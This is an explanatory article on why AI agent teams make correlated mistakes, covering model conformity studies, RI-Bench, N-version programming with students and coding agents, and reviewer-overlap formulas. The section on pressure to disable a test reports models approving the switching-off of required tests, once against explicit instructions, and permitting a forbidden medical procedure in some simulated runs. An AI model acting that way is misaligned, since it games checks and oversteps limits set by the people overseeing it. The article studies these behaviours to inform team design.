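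When one of the seven peers gave the right answer but belonged to the other group, the models followed their own group's wrong majority 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody objected. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Coding agents usually reason before they act, so the lower rate probably fits them better.

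Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, and larger models seemed to conform less because they could solve more of the tasks. A team is therefore most likely to lose independent opinions on hard problems, where it needs them most.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to a coding team, because results can change greatly with the experimental setup. Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong majority in 95.5% of cases in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but in at most 16.9% in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, which used different questions, wording and scoring. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), one model followed three wrong peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when the researchers hid that answer.

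Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity, using questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify Spain. In three of the four models, agents that had adopted the majority's wrong answer still carried clear internal traces of their original intermediate step. The researchers do not call these traces beliefs, but the finding suggests that a unanimous team may contain agents whose own working pointed to a different answer.

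### Senior agents in RI-Bench

The peers in these experiments mostly gave no reasons, and none was the model's subordinate. Xie and colleagues studied agents that must make a decision based on longer reports from subordinates. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, has three settings: the US Supreme Court, peer review at a machine-learning conference, and the parliamentary inquiries described earlier. None involves software. They chose these settings because public rules state how the senior person must handle the subordinates' material. They wrote that material in advance, changed one part of it while keeping the case the same, and observed what eight models did over 12,392 episodes.

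In the court setting, the agent played a judge who had to rule on a real Supreme Court case. The researchers changed one procedural fact in one side's argument, most often what the lower court had decided, and left the official record correct. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) stated the false fact as true. The correct record was in the same folder, so the agent could settle the matter by looking it up, but the models may also have remembered the cases. Without special instructions, though, the agents pointed out and rejected the false fact in just 9% of rulings.

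An agent can't check a record to settle whether a paper deserves to be accepted. In the peer-review setting, an agent playing the area chair read the paper, the authors' reply and four reviews, then recommended a decision. A second agent, the program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, then decided. In the test version, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it. The program chair sided with the vague majority in 20% of decisions with Claude Opus 5, 71% with GLM-5.3 and 48% on average.

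The models disagreed with the conference 31% of the time even when they saw only the paper, so not all of this was conformity. Showing them the reviews raised the disagreement rate by 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Opus 5 and a 47-point increase for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made little difference, so the models were responding to the side the text took. In a smaller test, the chairs followed larger majorities more often, siding with a 2–1 majority in 28% of decisions, a 3–1 majority in 53% and a 4–1 majority in 62%.

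The program chair, the second level of the hierarchy, corrected almost nothing. It had all the same documents as the area chair, but its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 episodes. Similarly, appointing a chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game-building groups.

Xie and colleagues then ran every case again with a short list of the senior role's duties in the prompt.

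| What the senior agent did, average of eight models | Role and task only | Duties stated |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a vague majority against the conference's decision | 48% | 28% |
| Followed a detailed majority in favor of the conference's decision | 99% | 91% |
| Pointed out and rejected the false fact in court | 9% | 25% |
| Dropped both of a witness's limitations from a cited claim | 47% | 33% |

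When given a list of their duties, the chairs followed the vague majority no more often than expected from their own reading of the paper. But they also became less willing to follow a majority that had argued its case in detail, so part of the change was a general suspicion of majorities. The list also nearly described the test, since it told the program chair to override any recommendation based only on a vote count. Someone designing a coding team would have to guess in advance which duty an agent is likely to neglect.

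The subordinates in RI-Bench were fixed texts that could not answer questions, and Xie and colleagues did not include a comparison without a hierarchy. The results therefore concern how agents use what they receive and do not establish that hierarchy itself causes the errors.

### Pressure to disable a test

Wu and colleagues tested group pressure on a software decision by having a teammate ask a model to approve disabling a required test and varying how many other teammates supported the request. Opus 5.5 approved it in 22% of runs when only one teammate asked and in 43–48% when four, eight or sixteen teammates backed it, so increasing the group beyond four made little difference.

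Teammates' support for the request, rather than their number, raised Opus's approval rate. Opus approved in 8% of runs when the other fifteen teammates were neutral and in 43% when all fifteen supported the request. Fable 5.1 never approved with one requester but did in 11% of runs with sixteen. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved. Susceptibility to a group therefore varies by model, and some of the best models showed none here.

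Opus seems to have given its approvals because it judged that the rule did not matter much. In a related task, one of the project's tests was wrong, and Opus let a teammate switch it off even though Opus's instructions forbade any change to the tests. When switching off a check could have hurt someone, Opus refused every time. Supporters still had a small effect in a simulated medical emergency. Opus never permitted a forbidden procedure for a single requester, but it did in up to 6% of runs when others backed the request.

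### Checking work against a shared understanding

If errors spread because nobody compares one agent's work with another's, a team could require that comparison. *RTADev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a team of five agents: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, a programmer and a test engineer. When an agent produces a document or piece of code, all the agents who worked before it compare the new work with their own earlier output, using a list of specific questions. If they all approve, the work enters a shared repository of what the team has agreed on. If any object, the objectors discuss the problem and the author tries again, up to a set limit.

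The RTADev paper gives an example of such an error in a program for editing stickers. The user wants to zoom in and out, but the project manager's plan is only to adjust the sticker "to a suitable size," and the programmer fixes the size at 300 by 300. In RTADev, the product manager would compare the plan and the code with the requirements document and should notice that zooming is missing.

On 120 programming tasks, RTADev implemented 63.8% of the required functions, compared with 41.0% for ChatDev, with GPT-4o-mini in both systems. RTADev used about 1.8 times as many tokens. When Liu and colleagues switched off RTADev's checks on 60 of the tasks, the share of functions it implemented fell from 71.7% to 40.8%. Removing only the check on the programmer's code lowered the share to 49.1%. This is good evidence that comparing documents catches errors that arise between them, at least with a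 small model from 2024.

The method has no such protection for the first document, which sets out the requirements. Only the user can check it against the original request, and Liu and colleagues made that step optional and skipped it in their experiments. If the product manager drops a requirement, as the planner did in the password-reset example, every later check can pass because all of them use the same faulty standard. The test engineer is supposed to compare the finished program with the original requirements, which gives the team one late chance to notice the omission.

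The experiments give little evidence of how often this would happen. The benchmark's requests already listed the core features point by point, so the product manager had less to misread than it would in a page of ordinary prose.

### When a report of an error counts as the error

Researchers who measure how errors spread can mistake an agent's report of a teammate's error for a new error. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this mistake in his own work and withdrew an earlier claim that sharing every agent's output with its teammates spreads false information through a team.

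In the experiment, three agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination, while the other two agents' instructions gave the right one. A language model judge checked each output against six facts and flagged every statement that contradicted one of them. When the agents saw all of one another's outputs, the average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge also flagged sentences that mentioned the wrong city without adopting it, such as a planner's note that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task is a trip to Barcelona.

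Rodrigues had three models from different developers label the saved outputs again, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The change in mentions is the sum of the changes in these two parts:

change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

+0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

The whole increase came from agents attributing the wrong value to someone else. How often they asserted it themselves did not detectably change. Of the 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the correct city.

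The wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport, and the booking agent's two teammates wrote five of every eight outputs. Even if the teammates never believed the error, mentioning it every time would raise the score by 2/6 × 5/8, or about 0.208, which is the most this distortion could add. The observed contribution from these reports was 0.204.

In a software planning task where the developer's instructions named the wrong platform, the project manager and tester likewise never asserted a wrong value, with or without sharing. The finding is limited because people have not yet checked the labels, the main comparison includes only ten trials with full sharing, and the prompts asked agents to point out discrepancies. When the agents used Llama, 2 of 40 teammate outputs did adopt the wrong destination. In later trials, the result depended on how Rodrigues combined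 two judges' verdicts. Assertions fell when both judges had to agree and rose slightly when one was enough.

Xie and colleagues' court test avoids the basic mistake, because it counts a false fact as adopted only if the ruling states it as true. But human reviewers checked 15 of the rulings that the automatic scoring had marked as adopting the error, and a majority of the reviewers agreed with the scoring on only five, so the real rate may be below 2.9%.

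## Do agents that work separately make the same mistakes?

Agents can make the same mistakes even when they never communicate. Experiments with student programmers in the 1980s and with coding agents in 2026 found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance. The programs' failures only partly overlap, so having several programs vote on the answer still removes many of them.

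### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All N versions run on the same input, and a voter, usually a small piece of code, compares their outputs and uses the majority answer. With three versions, one can be wrong without affecting the result.

The benefit depends on how often two versions fail on the same input, which engineers call a coincident failure. Suppose two versions each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs. If their failures are independent, so that one failing makes the other no more likely to fail, they should fail together on only about one input (1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000). But if both contain the same bug, they may fail together on all 1,000 and outvote a correct third version each time.

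### The 1986 experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program for an imaginary missile defense system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions on up to 100 radar points. One condition depended on whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius.

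Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a reference program they had tested heavily.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. From the individual failure rates, Knight and Leveson calculated the chance that at least two programs would fail on a given input if their failures were independent:

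P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

If the 27 programs failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 coincident failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The programs actually produced 1,255, and eight of them failed together on two of the inputs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

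Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Other students had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, explain that certain special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the program. Two programs can therefore fail together without sharing a bug, and in either case they can outvote a correct one.

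Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier trial, and they thought ambiguity had caused none of the shared faults. ORA, a company that worked on proving programs correct, cast some doubt on this in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994). It pointed out that the specification did not say how much rounding error to allow. When a distance almost equals the limit, two sound methods can round differently and give opposite answers, and the experiment would have counted one of them as a failure.

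Knight and Leveson had tried to prevent this by giving every student the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision, but one of their examples still fits ORA's description. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. There were only eight inputs on which this fault made more than one program fail, so it explains very few of the 1,255.

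Voting reduced failures even though some programs failed on the same inputs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed on only about one. A later NASA-led study of 20 other programs also ruled out independent failures, and voting cut failures from about 6,000 to 200 per million inputs.

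### The same program written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used 23 models in five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 combinations of tool, model and language. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no suggested algorithm.

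Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Of the other 21, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs that passed on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, including all 11 from Codex, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

If the programs had failed independently, they would have produced about 115 coincident failures, but they produced 429. This comparison understates the overlap because the worst program failed so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected by chance. The gap is much wider within each language.

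| Programs compared | Number | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

Coincident failures occurred on 419 inputs in each language but on only 429 inputs overall, so almost all of these inputs were the same across languages. Changing the language did not prevent shared failures, and changing the tool reduced them only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools.

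### A wrong circle and an unclear angle

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on conditions 9 and 14, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle is less than 90 degrees, but if one angle is greater than 90 degrees, the circle through the points can be far too large.

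Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1):

- The smallest circle containing them has its center at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The first two points are on its edge, and the third is inside, one unit from the center.
- The circle passing through all three has its center at (5, −12) and a radius of 13.

If the specified radius is 6, the points fit. A program with the bug compares 13 with 6 and reports that they do not.

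The bug passed the screening because it rarely changed the output. The program only has to check whether at least one suitable group of points exists, so misjudging one triangle often makes no difference if another group is suitable. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A single test designed around a flat triangle would be much more likely to catch the bug.

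Conditions 3 and 10 caused a different kind of failure. Both test whether the angle formed by three points is far enough from 180 degrees, but the specification does not make clear which side of the angle to measure. The choice can affect the result because the limited-precision comparison treats the two sides slightly differently, even though an angle of 170 degrees on one side and 190 on the other are both 10 degrees from 180. The failing programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview measured the opposite side from the reference program and disagreed with it in borderline cases. With a different reference program, the same code might have been counted as correct.

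Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is a fair description of the angle errors, since a clearer sentence would settle which angle to measure. But whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, so unclear wording doesn't explain the circle errors. The agents that drew the wrong circle seem to have understood the request and chosen the wrong geometry.

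### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors from a bug that two of them shared.

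| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but voting reduced the students' failures about 17-fold and the agents' only about threefold. This is probably because many of the faulty agent programs failed on exactly the same inputs, whereas the students' faults were more varied.

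The exact numbers depend on the test data, so the two experiments are hard to compare closely. The Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes a rerun of some of the agents' programs with the radar points bunched together instead of spread evenly. In three of the programs, the failure rate rose by as much as 3.9 times. Ron and colleagues also tested only one specification and collected one program from each combination, so their results do not show how much two attempts by the same model in the same language have in common.

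### Twelve models on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages. They used three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution, and collected five attempts from each model for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as the earlier experiments had screened theirs.

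For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance:

E = F₁ × F₂ / T

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests that the two programs failed, and T is the number of tests. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and the other fails 5, they should have about 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures in common by chance. The formula uses each program's own failure count, so two programs do not count as similar just because both fail often.

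The researchers then calculated a score by dividing the difference between the observed and expected overlap by its standard deviation, the typical size of such differences when they arise by chance alone. A score of 0 means the overlap equals what chance would predict. If the two programs in the example shared 4 failures instead of 2, they would score about 2.4.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs overlapped by more than chance could plausibly explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Part of this increase probably comes from the number of tests. Each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and the same degree of overlap produces a higher score when there are more tests.

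The formula also assumes that all tests are equally difficult. If one test is much harder than the rest, two programs may both fail it for unrelated reasons. Nogueira and colleagues therefore examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On some problems, many programs did fail the same tests for the same reason, such as an algorithm that was too slow for large inputs.

In other problems, programs with the same flaw failed different tests. One task involved values arranged on a grid, and its 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignored how the values were arranged.

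Nogueira and colleagues measured how much this overlap reduces the benefit of voting by comparing the actual improvement with the improvement possible if failures were independent. For example, if voting could have raised reliability by 10 points with independent failures but raised it by only 4, it achieved 0.4 of the possible gain.

| Programs that voted | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
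|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Running one model several times helped least, giving about a quarter of the benefit possible if the runs made mistakes independently. Changing the prompt helped very little, and using different models helped most. The benefit also depended on which models were combined. The mistakes of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least of any pair, and groups of five programs drawn from these two models achieved 69% of the possible gain.

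Even so, average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. If one model is much stronger than the rest, letting the weaker ones vote with it may gain nothing. These results come from short contest problems and mostly small or older models, so the exact shares may differ for current agents working on large projects. They also concern programs that vote, not reviewers who read one another's code.

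### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

The evidence conflicts on whether this overlap shrinks as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On Helm, a public comparison of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a larger set of 349 models collected by the company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

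Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models built on the same architecture. The most accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a developer.

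Models sold under different brand names can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct wherever it had made the same ones. A reviewing agent that checks another agent's answer against its own could likewise approve a mistake they both made.

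Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code. Stronger models' errors overlapped less with other models' errors than weaker models' did, although errors from repeated attempts by the same strong model still overlapped heavily. They suggest that stronger models avoid simple errors that many weaker ones make. Of the 254 programs that were too slow on one problem, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest models.

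Kim and colleagues compared which wrong answer the models gave, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the programs failed, regardless of the output. An accurate model's remaining mistakes may also fall mostly on questions with one especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect official answer. Either pattern would raise agreement between models on a multiple-choice test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to being right.

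The contest results are the more relevant evidence for agents that write software, but the study did not include the largest models available. Ron and colleagues used stronger models and still found one widespread bug, though none of the Codex programs had it. These results don't settle whether the best coding agents' errors are becoming more or less alike.

### When the majority is wrong

Choosing the most common answer works if mistakes are scattered and correct programs agree. It fails when more programs share a mistake than get the right answer. In the triangle example, suppose two of three programs compute the circle through the points and the third computes the smallest circle that contains them. The first two report that the points do not fit, so the only correct answer is outvoted.

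Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) call this the "popularity trap" in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*. They had ten small models each propose ten fixes for each of 525 bugs in real Java projects. They then tried various rules for choosing among the 100 proposals per bug. Each rule selected ten, and the bug counted as solved if any of those ten passed the project's tests.

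| How the ten proposals were chosen | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the other proposals | 22–25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| As different from one another as possible | 157–164 |
| Perfect choice from all 100 | 205 |

The ranges cover two measures of code similarity. Choosing the most similar proposals did far worse than the best single model, which solved 112 bugs. Many bugs had a correct fix among the 100 proposals, but only a few models had found it, so choosing by similarity discarded it.

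This test is harder on consensus than an ordinary vote, because the researchers compared the text of the proposals, not what the programs did when they ran. Ten proposals that closely resemble the rest may also be nearly identical to each other, which wastes nine of the ten chances to solve the problem. On a set of contest problems, choosing for similarity solved 103–104, choosing for variety solved 160–162, and taking one proposal from each model solved 169.

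Variety also helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer afterwards. Here, the project's tests provided one. Without good tests, a team would have ten different proposals and no reliable way to choose between them.

A team can also treat a disagreement as a warning instead of settling it by vote. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that did this, each running two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between the programs controlling the wing flaps and slats disconnected the system, and the crew could land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a difference turned the signals red. A team of agents could stop and ask a person when its programs disagree, which would keep a correct minority from being outvoted. But two programs with the same bug would give the same wrong answer, so the team would have no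 disagreement to report.

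## How much does another reviewer add when errors overlap?

A second reviewer helps only by catching defects that the first one missed. If both tend to miss the same defects, the second adds little, however well it performs alone. For two reviewers, a short formula shows how much this overlap reduces the benefit of adding the second. With more reviewers, the benefit also depends on whether there are defects that none of them can detect.

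### Two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers examine the same code separately, and one objection is enough to stop a change. If each misses a share m of the defects, the share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the share of defects both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent. In the second term, r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same defects. In the table, each reviewer misses 30% of defects (m = 0.3).

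| Correlation r | Defects that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches 70% of all defects, but only 35% of those the first one let through.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations outside software. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but would have been wrong together on fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

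Kohli converts the correlation into a number of "effective" votes, where k is the number of models:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more models could never raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. But the formula applies to pooled votes, so nine reviewers may still catch more defects than two when any one of them can block a change.

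### Defects that no reviewer can see

In the password-reset example, the rule that a link works only once was missing from the plan. Nine reviewers who read only the plan would have no more evidence of the omission than one. Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, models this as a blind spot that a whole group of reviewers shares. If a share c of defects is invisible to the group, and each reviewer independently misses a share q of the rest, then the share that gets past n reviewers is:

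P(all miss) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Suppose 15% of defects are in a blind spot that all reviewers share, and each reviewer misses 30% of defects overall. Each reviewer then misses another 15% of all defects from the 85% that are visible, a miss rate of 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6%, on visible defects. The share of all defects that two reviewers both miss is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176², or 17.6%. With five reviewers, the share that all of them miss is 15.0%. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the share missed can't fall below 15%.

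The correlation between two of these reviewers is about 0.41, but the floor, meaning the share of defects missed however many reviewers are added, can't be calculated from the correlation alone. In another group, every reviewer might catch the same 49% of defects and have an independent 59% chance of missing each remaining defect. Those reviewers would also miss 30% each and have the same correlation, but their floor would be zero, because each added reviewer could catch defects the others missed.

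| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with 15% invisible | Missed by all, with 51% hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% | 3.6% |

A team that has tried only two reviewers cannot tell which of the last two columns applies to it, so it cannot know whether a fifth reviewer would be nearly worthless or still useful.

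Zietsman (2026) gives a possible example of a blind spot. Four AI reviewers each examined a function for checking medical diagnosis codes five times, without a specification. The function ignored a rule that codes for the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis. All 20 reviews missed this bug, but a test written from the rule caught it. Three of the reviewers also missed another planted bug every time, while Google's Gemini caught it in all five runs. A blind spot is therefore specific to a group of reviewers and can disappear when a reviewer with different knowledge joins. Zietsman deliberately chose obscure rules, so the experiment does not show how large the blind spot is in ordinary work.

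Gutiérrez's full formula also allows for failed repairs. If the coder fixes only 90% of the reported defects, five reviewers with a 15% blind spot leave 23.5% of defects in the program, not 15%. More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If five reviewers each independently object to 10% of correct changes, 41% of correct changes will draw at least one objection.

### Why separate programs fail together

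Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a shared failure probably varies with the input. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programs that would fail on it, out of all the programs people might write for the task.

On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently in this model. If an input has difficulty d, both fail on it with probability d². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of d², which equals:

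P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Suppose a tenth of inputs defeat half of all programs, and the rest defeat none:

- The mean difficulty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so one program fails on 5% of inputs.
- If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs.
- They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of inputs. The variance supplies the other 2.25 percentage points.

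The programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, although neither programmer copied the other. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 5% to 50%. Their failures would be independent only if every input were equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. Eckhardt and Lee's formula replaces r × m(1 − m) in the two-reviewer formula with the variance, and the correlation in this example is 0.47.

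The benefit of extra programs depends on how the team combines them. In this example, each program has a 50% chance of being wrong on a hard input, and so does a majority vote among any odd number of them. Voting therefore fails on 5% of all inputs, as often as a single program. If each program had a 60% chance of being wrong on a hard input, a vote among three would fail slightly more often than one program (6.5% of all inputs against 6%). In both cases, stopping whenever two programs disagree, as the Airbus A310's flap controls do, works better than voting.

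So variation in difficulty alone is enough to produce coincident failures like those Ron and colleagues counted. Kohli tried to measure how much difficulty contributed by grouping items by how much the 100 people had disagreed on them. Differences between the groups explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent models would have achieved. This is weak evidence against Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because the questions that people disagree on are not necessarily the ones that models find hard.

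Their model also gives averages over all possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. When agents read one another's work, their errors can overlap even more than the formula predicts, because the agents may no longer fail independently even on a given input.

### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. An input may be hard for method A and easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulties:

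P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose each method again fails half the time on a tenth of inputs, but not necessarily the same tenth.

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Joint failures |
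|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0.25%, as independence predicts |
| None | 0% |

Better-than-independent results are therefore possible, but a team cannot count on them in advance. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of both models, finds no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and warns against choosing a method only because it is different. For example, if method B failed on 60% of all inputs regardless of difficulty, its failures would be independent of A's, but A and B would still fail together on 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of inputs, more than the 2.5% for two programs written by method A.

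The same reasoning applies to finding defects in a single program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment with students trained in railway signaling. Twenty-seven students read the code of two programs, each with eight planted faults, and 36 others tested the programs by running them. Littlewood and colleagues used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate how often two people working separately would both miss a fault.

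| Two separate checks | Faults left in Program 1 | Faults left in Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people test | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reads and one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reads and one tests, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 2, 94% of testers but only 15% of readers missed one fault, and 81% of readers but only 28% of testers missed another. A tester paired with a reader did better than independence predicts because each method tended to catch faults that the other missed. This pair also beat two readers on both programs, although the average tester was slightly worse than the average reader. The covariance between testers' and readers' miss rates was negative in one program and slightly positive in the other, but with only eight faults per program, chance could explain the difference.

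Two agents that run the same model with the same instructions resemble two people using the same method. If one agent reads the code and the other writes tests from the specification, they are closer to two people using different methods.

### Reviewers meet only the author's errors

Review is a case of joint failure, because a defect gets through when the author makes an error and the reviewer misses it. The reviewer's ability therefore matters only on the parts of the task the author got wrong, which are not a random sample of the task.

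Return to the example in which a tenth of inputs defeat half of all programs. A reviewer that works out the answers itself, and is as reliable as the author, is right on 95% of inputs. But all the author's failures are on hard inputs, where the reviewer is right only half the time:

P(reviewer wrong, given author wrong) = mean difficulty + variance / mean difficulty = 0.05 + 0.0225/0.05 = 50%

The reviewer could miss at most 50% of the errors in this example, because it would notice a disagreement if it reached a different wrong answer. Its 95% average accuracy is still a poor guide to the share of errors it would catch.

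A reviewer's accuracy can also be misleading. If 95% of changes are correct, a reviewer that approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before review. A reviewer that approves everything has a gain of zero. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, and found that models that solved more problems tended to accept more of the wrong answers that they or closely related models had produced.

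A reviewer's catch rate can therefore depend heavily on which model wrote the work. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, whose wrong answers were often well structured and internally consistent. A stronger model can still be the better choice of author. If the weak model were wrong 40% of the time and the strong one 10%, the reviewer would miss errors in 12.8% of all the weak model's answers and 8.3% of the strong model's.

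### Measuring a team's own overlap

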